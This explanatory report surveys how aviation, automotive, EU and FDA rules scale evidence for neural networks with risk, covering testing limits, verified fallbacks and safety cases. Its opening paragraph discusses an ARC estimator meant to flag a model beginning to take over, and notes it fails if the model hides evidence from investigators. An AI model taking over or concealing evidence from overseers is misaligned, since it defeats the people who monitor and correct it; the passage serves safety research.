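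An estimator also estimates only the quantities that people specify. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, writes that it would never report that a model "is trying" to take over. People could instead use it to estimate the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong, which should jump when the model begins trying to take over. He concedes that this fails if the model could hide the evidence from investigators. One reader objected that nothing inside a model determines which outcomes people should count as acceptable. This problem applies equally to proofs, because someone has to specify what safe behaviour is before it can be proved.

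Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but that finding them is probably not practical. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He still considers the work worth pursuing because he sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

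## How do regulators make assurance demands rise with risk?

Safety engineers had to decide how much evidence was enough long before neural networks were used in aircraft. They usually assign a component an integrity level based on how badly its failure could hurt people and, in many industries, how likely that harm is. The level determines what evidence the manufacturer has to produce. AI regulators have adopted this idea under the name of proportionality.

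### Software levels in aircraft and cars

Aircraft engineers classify each possible failure by its worst effect, and the rules limit how often a failure of that kind may happen. The same classification puts any software that could cause the failure in one of five levels. DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011 that aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept, lists objectives for each level:

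| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Objectives | What the tests must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | Show that each condition can change a decision by itself |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Send every decision both ways |
| C | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Run every statement |
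| D | Slightly more work or discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | No such requirement |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | No such requirement |

The rates apply to the whole aircraft system. Engineers do not assign a rate to the software, because its faults are design mistakes and nobody could test it long enough to measure one failure in a billion hours. Instead, the level determines how carefully people must develop and check the program. At Level A, someone independent of the developer must check 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with five of 62 at Level C.

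The earlier loan rule shows what the last column means. The bank approves anyone who has an income and either savings or a guarantor. At Level C, the tests only have to run the line of code that applies this rule. At Level B, they must include an approval and a refusal. At Level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes only four of the eight possible applicants. An applicant with an income and savings but no guarantor is approved. She would be refused if she lacked either the income or the savings, but approved if she had a guarantor instead of savings.

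Tests like these reveal almost nothing about a neural network, even at Level A. Its program is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies max(0, z), and a single input usually runs every line and both branches of max(0, z). A badly trained network would pass as easily as a good one, because its behaviour depends on the weights, which the program treats as data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly argues that DO-178 is insufficient for AI because engineers develop conventional software from written requirements but AI systems from data.

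Carmakers use a standard called ISO 26262, which has four levels from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate the severity of the harm a failure could cause (1 to 3), how often drivers are in a situation where the failure would matter (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control (1 to 3). A total of 10 puts the component at level D, 9 at C, 8 at B and 7 at A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Brakes that fail at motorway speed would score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If most drivers could still stop safely, the total would drop to 9 and the carmaker would need less evidence that the brakes are safe.

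Neither standard requires formal proofs at any level. A supplement to DO-178C lets manufacturers replace some tests with proofs. ISO 26262 lists formal verification as "recommended" at levels C and D, but code inspection as "highly recommended."

### How EASA grades aviation AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adapting this system to machine learning. It grades an AI by how much authority it has and how much harm a failure could do. At Level 0, the AI processes information without any link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person, for example by suggesting a route. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention.

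EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, lists objectives for companies that want approval. It is not yet definitive, but companies can use it to prepare. A chapter on proportionality adjusts the objectives according to the application's risk, with a further adjustment for information security.

EASA uses "robustness" to mean performance in adverse conditions. Its closest term to local robustness is "stability", which means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. Under objective LM-13, applicants should verify the trained model's robustness and document the results. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA expects the evidence to include edge and corner cases within the conditions the system is designed for, and test inputs from outside those conditions. Objective IMP-10 sets the same requirement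 for the version of the model that will run on the aircraft. This check matters because rounding can make that version behave differently from the trained model.

Some networks can be checked more thoroughly. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks replaced a large table of advice, so engineers can run each network on every entry in the table and compare the answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* presents a method built on this kind of comparison, which leaves no uncertainty about the entries. Unlike a verifier's proof, the comparison does not cover values between entries, so it is complete only if the system first rounds each input to an entry.

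EASA distinguishes between the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need and those that a pilot or controller needs during operation. Applicants should also ensure that the explanations they give operators are valid, based on measurements or on an estimate of the uncertainty. This is a higher standard than supplying a heat map, but an applicant can meet it without a proof. EASA accepts that people may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough, so its guidance includes a separate part on reducing the remaining risk by other means.

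The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out most large neural networks, including any proved robust, because a proof of robustness does not make a network understandable.

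### From guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA began turning its guidance into regulation with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems. EASA told Halldale that the assurance a system needs depends on both its authority and its effect on safety, and that the first rules deliberately limit how critical an AI system may be. The rules also forbid safety-related systems from continuing to learn during operation, because a network that changes after approval is no longer the one the regulator assessed.

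The 120mAGL Editorial Team, which writes about drone regulation, summarises EASA's proposal in *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. A company would classify each hazard from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no impact) and estimate its likelihood per hour of operation. Severity and likelihood together would set an assurance level between AL2 and AL6. The proposal excludes any system whose failure could be catastrophic, so for now there would be no AI counterpart to Level A software. It also excludes AI tools that verify other systems, unless a person independently checks their results.

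These details may still change. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to specific fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance for comment in June 2026. The draft adds Level 3 systems, which have more authority, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In some of the operations it covers, the person responsible may be far away or absent. Approval may come much later than the guidance. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

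### Risk and reliance

EASA (2026) argues in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI.

Suppose two workshops use the same network to look for cracks in X-rays of turbine blades. In the first, an inspector examines every image before she sees the network's answer. In the second, she examines only the images that the network flags. A missed crack is equally dangerous in both workshops, but only the second relies on the network to find it. Under EASA's approach, the first workshop might not have to qualify the network, which means formally showing that it is fit for this use. The second would have to, and the effort required would depend on how dangerous a missed crack is.

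The first inspector's check is much less useful if she sees the network's answer beforehand. In the experiment with American clinicians, advice from a biased model reduced their accuracy by 11 percentage points, although they could reject it. EASA also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

DO-178C already has a similar rule for ordinary software tools, which need qualification only if nobody verifies their output. This rule favours verifiers that produce certificates, because a manufacturer that checks every certificate with a separate program has less reason to qualify the verifier.

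EASA told the Asian and Pacific authorities to look for robustness testing, including evidence from abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also said that the level of detail in explanations should suit the safety and operational context. It did not mention proofs for either robustness or explanations.

### Formal methods as optional evidence

EASA has nevertheless studied what proofs could contribute, in a joint project with the American equipment maker Collins Aerospace. They applied formal and statistical methods to a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft's mechanical bearings. In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), EASA and Collins Aerospace (2023) concluded that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended, and that each of these corresponds to objectives in EASA's guidance.

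An intended behaviour for such a network might be that stronger vibration never increases the predicted life. Let g(x) be the prediction for sensor readings x, and let x′ be the same readings with stronger vibration. The property is then

g(x′) ≤ g(x) for every such pair within the operating range.

A verifier can try to prove this by bounding g(x′) − g(x) from above while tracking both inputs together, as global robustness tools do. A proof would rule out errors in which a bearing appears to recover as it wears out. An accuracy figure could hide such errors.

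The project had a fairly easy case because ground staff use the estimates to plan maintenance, and nobody relies on them to steer the aircraft. EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded that the tools need more development before they can handle larger networks with many inputs. The report does not recommend a particular method. EASA planned to use the results in MLEAP, a research project it launched in May 2022 to study practical ways to assess robustness, generalisation and data quality.

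The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods when assessing the robustness of neural networks. It is a voluntary methodology and sets no pass mark, so someone still has to choose the perturbation set and decide how many inputs need a proof. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard while one proves robustness at a radius of 1/255 and the other attempts 8/255.

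### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sorts systems by use into four tiers of risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans nine practices in the top tier, including social scoring. High-risk uses, the next tier, have to meet detailed requirements. Limited-risk uses mainly have to meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and minimal-risk uses are largely unregulated by the Act.

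A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is on a list. The listed uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing whether someone should get a loan. If the bank in the earlier examples used a neural network to score loan applicants, that network would be high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, as a cybersecurity issue. Developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them where appropriate. Adversarial training, an input filter or a proof of local robustness could each count as such a measure. The article sets no perturbation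 radius or minimum certified accuracy.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the developer tested and, where applicable, describe any features of the system that help explain its output. Under Article 86, people can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in some decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The loan applicant could therefore ask the bank why it had refused her, but the Act does not require the bank to prove that the features it names were sufficient for the refusal, or to use any particular method to identify them.

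The EU AI Act raises its demands in large steps. High-risk systems face a long list of duties that minimal-risk systems do not, but the list is the same for a system that sorts job applications and one that guides a surgical robot. Within the high-risk tier, how far the duties scale with risk depends mostly on how people interpret words such as "appropriate". DO-178C instead gives each software level its own set of objectives.

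Technical standards could make those words more precise. A company that follows a standard officially published for this purpose is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers companies' quality management. No official standard under the Act yet specifies how much robustness is enough.

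This delay also changed the law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk requirements as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The result is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It cites the late standards, together with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. These are the dates:

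| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety function. A system now has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance do not qualify. The provider's stated purpose therefore matters more than it does in aviation, where the software level depends on what could happen if the software failed.

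Aircraft largely remain outside the Act's own approval system, and aviation authorities keep their existing procedures for assessing and enforcing compliance. But when the Commission makes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to more parts of aviation law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the high-risk requirements.

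### The FDA and the credibility of a model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from the decision that a model supports. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not the use of AI to discover drugs.

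The framework has seven steps. A company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's exact role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use, and rates the model's risk. The risk depends on the model's influence, meaning how much its output counts compared with other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision. The company then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for its role. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it early.

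In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants to use a model to predict which trial participants are unlikely to have the reaction, so that those participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in a clinic. The model alone would make this decision, so its influence is high. A mistake could leave someone without help during the reaction, so the consequences are serious. The FDA therefore considers the model high-risk.

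In another example, a model uses images to check whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. A wrong volume could harm patients, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch before release. That independent measurement reduces the model's influence and therefore its risk. EASA's idea of reliance works similarly.

A higher rating requires more rigorous evidence. The company has to describe the model and its training data in more detail and report its performance on separate test data, with a measure of the uncertainty. Suppose the company in the first example has records of 300 people who had the reaction, and the model would have kept all of them in the clinic. If future participants resemble them, the company can be 95% confident that the model would miss fewer than about 1% of such people. If one participant in 50 has the reaction, the company would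 need about 15,000 records to find those 300 cases. This would still be a statistical guarantee about participants like those in the records. It would not rule out the possibility that a small change in one person's blood test could reverse the model's answer.

If the evidence is too weak, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, introduce controls to reduce the risk, change the model, or give up the proposed use. In the first example, a nurse could phone every participant who went home, which would make a wrong prediction less dangerous.

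The FDA recognises that it can be hard to understand how a complex model reaches its conclusions. Its main response is to ask companies to explain how they built and tested the model. This helps reviewers but does not explain individual predictions, and the framework does not require proof that explanations of individual predictions are correct.

### Does any of these rules require a proof?

None of these regulatory frameworks requires either a mathematical proof that a neural network is robust or an explanation proved correct. A company may submit a proof as part of its evidence under any of them. For a small network with few inputs, such as an aircraft controller, a proof would be strong evidence for the property it covers.

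Regulators have practical reasons not to demand more assurance. Verifiers can't yet handle many of the networks companies want to use, so a general requirement for verification would effectively ban them. A rule would also have to specify what to prove. If it required local robustness at one fixed radius, a manufacturer could meet it with a collision-avoidance network that still let two aircraft come too close, because the distance between them depends on how the pilot responds and how fast the aircraft can climb.

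Dolcetti and colleagues, who want guarantees before any machine-learning system goes on sale, would therefore have to persuade regulators to go well beyond the current rules. EASA's proposal to exclude AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic comes closest, but it limits use, and a proof of robustness would not lift that limit. Under the AI Act and the FDA's framework, a company may use a network for a high-risk decision without any proof if its other evidence is good enough.

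## What can be done when the risk is high and no proof is available?

Under the principle of proportionality, a system that could kill people needs the strongest evidence, which can include a proof if the network is small. But many dangerous tasks, such as recognising pedestrians, need large networks that verifiers cannot yet handle at useful perturbation sizes. For these networks, the obvious substitute for a proof is a very long test.

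### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. After a run without failures, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the limit is

p ≤ 3/n.

If each hour of operation counts as one trial, we can work out how long a failure-free test would have to last. The rates in this table are the limits for aircraft systems at Levels D, C, B and A:

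| Highest failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 copies running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Testing is therefore practical for modest requirements but infeasible for the strictest one. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

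The strictest requirement, one failure in a billion hours, is still reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the test enough. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers cannot simply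 count the testing hours logged before it. Retraining a neural network raises the same problem, because it can change every weight.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely. If a system makes one decision a month and engineers can test each decision in a tenth of a second, they can simulate enough months in about 16 days. A flight controller that makes ten decisions a second would need more than a million years of testing.

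Computers have since made simulated testing much cheaper. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether we can trust the program that marks each result right or wrong. If a simulator never produces low winter sun, no number of hours of testing will show how a pedestrian detector performs in it.

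### Restricting the use

Regulators can keep networks out of the most dangerous roles. EASA's 2024 guidance excludes machine-learning components that contain anything at software Level A or B, because companies do not yet have accepted ways to meet some objectives at those levels. If a component learns from unlabelled data, the limit is Level D. EASA intends to revisit these limits as people gain experience.

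Experience in less critical roles can justify only some of the next steps. A hundred million hours without a failure would support a claim of at most three failures per 100 million hours, which is good enough for Level B but 30 times too weak for Level A.

The nuclear industry has limited how reliable engineers may assume software to be. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, British guidelines did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 failure-free test demands could support that figure. The protection system of the Sizewell B power station had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, so under that guideline something besides the software would have to supply the remaining factor of 1,000. For learned models, *GURU* (2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in an assessment,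 expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

Any restriction also blocks systems that would have saved lives. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

### Keeping the network small enough to verify

Engineers can sometimes design the task so that a small network is enough. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this for networks that advise pilots to turn, climb or descend. They used a closed-loop analysis to prove that networks for both horizontal and vertical manoeuvres could be safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. When they loosened these limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe, and they had to modify the controllers to restore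 the guarantee.

This works because the networks receive only a few numbers, such as distances and speeds. If a large network estimates those numbers from a camera image, the proof holds only when the estimates are right. The aircraft then depends on a network that nobody can verify and that the proof does not cover.

### Surrounding the network with a verified fallback

A network can also run unverified if a simpler system can override it. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple, verifiable backup. A monitor switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe state.

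Suppose a network drives a delivery vehicle at 20 metres per second, and the backup can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. From that speed the vehicle needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the network can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle could travel 2.0 metres before the next check and then need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore let the network drive only while the nearest obstacle ahead is more than about 43.2 metres away. For a stationary obstacle, the proof involves only this arithmetic and the brakes, so the network can have any number of parameters.

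A similar system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), already protects military pilots. It takes control if an aircraft is about to hit the ground, but only at a point when a human pilot would already have acted. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) classes it as run-time assurance, the general name for this approach, and calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. Auto GCAS contains no neural network, and the pilot is the unverified controller it guards against. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of a related technique on an F-16, control barrier functions, which are formulas that define a safe region and the commands that keep the aircraft inside it.

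Fallbacks depend on information about their surroundings. The delivery vehicle's monitor needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. If it gets that distance from the same camera as the network, fog could cause errors in both. Engineers therefore prefer a different sensor or method for the backup, but they can't assume that the backup and the network will fail independently.

Butler and Finelli show how much depends on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably never reveal it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood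 and Strigini suggest this happens partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

A monitor's performance is also difficult to measure. If the vehicle brakes and nothing happens, an engineer has to work out what would have happened without braking to decide whether it was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that count a monitor's errors without separating needless interventions from missed dangers. They found that assessors can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such records even when they try to be cautious.

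A safe vehicle may still fail at its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters mainly prevent collisions and similar local dangers, without checking whether the vehicle can still complete its route. An ambulance that stopped at every doubtful shadow would satisfy such a filter but reach the patient too late. A car can at least stop, but some tasks have no safe fallback. For example, a doctor who withholds a diagnosis may harm the patient as much as one who gives the wrong diagnosis.

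### Using a model that people can read

Rudin's argument for readable models is strongest for tables of meaningful data, but engineers who control machinery have a similar choice. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) compares neural networks with older controllers that follow handwritten rules or optimise an explicit model of the equipment. These older controllers can satisfy safety constraints by construction. Researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have trained a network to imitate one such controller for a cooling tower. If the network can't be verified, CERN could keep the original controller.

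The process industry's main safety standard, IEC 61511, does not currently cover neural networks for safety functions, which favours the older methods by default. But those methods are sometimes slower or less efficient, and their guarantees depend on an accurate model of the equipment. Nobody has handwritten rules that recognise pedestrians in photographs well enough to replace a neural network.

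### Combining partial evidence in a safety case

When no single piece of evidence is enough, engineers can assemble a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the delivery vehicle, the evidence might be a proof about braking, test results for the obstacle sensor and a record of supervised driving. ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, provides a structure for examining such evidence. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that the main claim has to be explicit because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

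A safety case can show where proof and testing support each other. Mitsch (2022), in *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes ModelPlex, a tool that turns the system model used in a proof into a monitor, which detects when the real system departs from that model. For example, if the proof assumes that the brakes achieve a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the monitor could detect that they achieve only 3 on a wet road. Mitsch also warns that a proof can succeed for the wrong reason, for instance because the model leaves out the dangerous behaviour.

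Adding up partial evidence helps less than one might expect. Suppose a company's development method has produced ten acceptable systems in a row, and we know nothing else about it. By a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, the next system has an 11/12 chance (about 92%) of being acceptable. That is encouraging, but far too low to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

The remaining doubt can also account for most of the risk. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. If she knows nothing about how the system behaves when that claim is wrong, it might then fail every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1.01%, nearly all of it from her doubt. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue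 that such doubt is rarely avoidable and that safety cases will continue to rely on expert judgement. Two experts may therefore disagree about whether the same safety case justifies approving the system.

*CUBICS* (2026) tries to make these judgements more explicit for self-driving vehicles. It combines tests, field data and other evidence into a stated level of confidence, with separate failure rates for different situations. Separate rates prevent thousands of easy motorway miles from hiding poor performance on wet city streets, but they leave less data for each situation.

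### Objections to proportionality

All these options assume that someone has judged the risk correctly, usually before the system has been used. Littlewood and Strigini note that some industries set no special requirements for computers because they adopted them before clearly seeing the dangers. The risks of new functions are especially hard to judge because nobody has seen how people will respond to them.

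A partial remedy is to deploy in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal in which a small fleet operates first and expands as evidence accumulates. If someone starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for t hours without failure, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of t/(t + s) that it will run for another s hours without failure. After 900 hours without failure, the next 100 would carry a 10% risk of at least one failure. The first stage has no such evidence, so the people exposed to it bear an unmeasured risk. Littlewood and Strigini accept that society might set lower requirements at the start of a system's life, provided that it openly treats this as a decision about acceptable risk. EASA, however, insists that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations in aviation.

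Developers also have a financial reason to classify their systems as low-risk. A supplier that describes a braking aid as a convenience feature may avoid months of work. Regulators can make misclassification harder if they classify systems by their possible effects, as aviation does, and have someone independent check the result. EASA's 2024 guidance also forbids developers to lower the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning component. Independent checks need access and expertise, and a supplier will usually know more about its system than the regulator.

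Small risks can also add up. If a network gives harmful advice once in a million answers, a clinic that uses it 100 times a day might wait decades to see a case. Across 100 million answers a day, there would be about 100 cases. Copies of the network also share the same faults, so a single unusual event could make thousands of them fail together. Proportionality can account for this if regulators count total exposure, as in the calculation for 1,000 aircraft. Total exposure is difficult to count when many companies use the same network and none of them knows how often the others use it.

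A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single use from which to judge the risk. It is best to assess each use separately, as the FDA and EASA already do. Under EASA's approach, a language model that drafts a test plan might need no formal qualification if a colleague fully and independently checks the plan, but one that writes instructions for a mechanic to follow unchecked would need it. The model itself must still be examined, however, because a hospital or an airline usually can't inspect the training of a model it rents from another company.

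None of these objections justifies demanding the same evidence for every system, because a uniform standard would either ban harmless uses or be too weak for dangerous ones. The objections do show that a risk rating is itself a claim that needs evidence and regular review.

### What an unproved explanation can add

EASA would admit explanations as part of the evidence. Its guidance calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system and lists uses such as finding the limits of a model, exposing bias and investigating accidents. Mitsch wants the explanations that certifiers receive to come from formal models and proofs, which they can examine in as much detail as they need. Marques-Silva would require proved explanations for all high-risk uses. London would accept good trial results without any explanation.

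The disagreement narrows if we ask what each explanation is supposed to establish. Suppose one in five networks of a certain type has a serious hidden fault. A pixel map reveals the fault in 30% of the faulty networks and gives a false alarm in 10% of the sound ones. If the map shows a fault, the chance that the network has one rises from 20% to 43%, which is a good reason to investigate. If the map shows no fault, the chance falls only to 16%.

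In a low-risk use, such as sorting holiday photographs, a reassuring saliency map may be all the assurance anyone needs beyond an ordinary accuracy test. If a network looks for cracks in turbine blades and an inspector also examines every blade, the developer can use a map to choose tests, then include the results in the safety case. If a network steers a vehicle, the developer should have to investigate a suspicious map but get no credit for a reassuring one, because a drop in risk from 20% to 16% is negligible when the requirement is one failure in a billion hours.

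Those who would exclude explanations altogether can reply that reviewers will not follow this rule. Clinicians in the diagnosis experiment followed bad advice even when the heat maps gave them a reason to reject it, and a certifier with a long file to review and a deadline may be no better at discounting a plausible picture. As a precaution, reviewers could first judge the safety case without the reassuring explanations. If they would not approve the system on the remaining evidence, the explanations should not change their decision.
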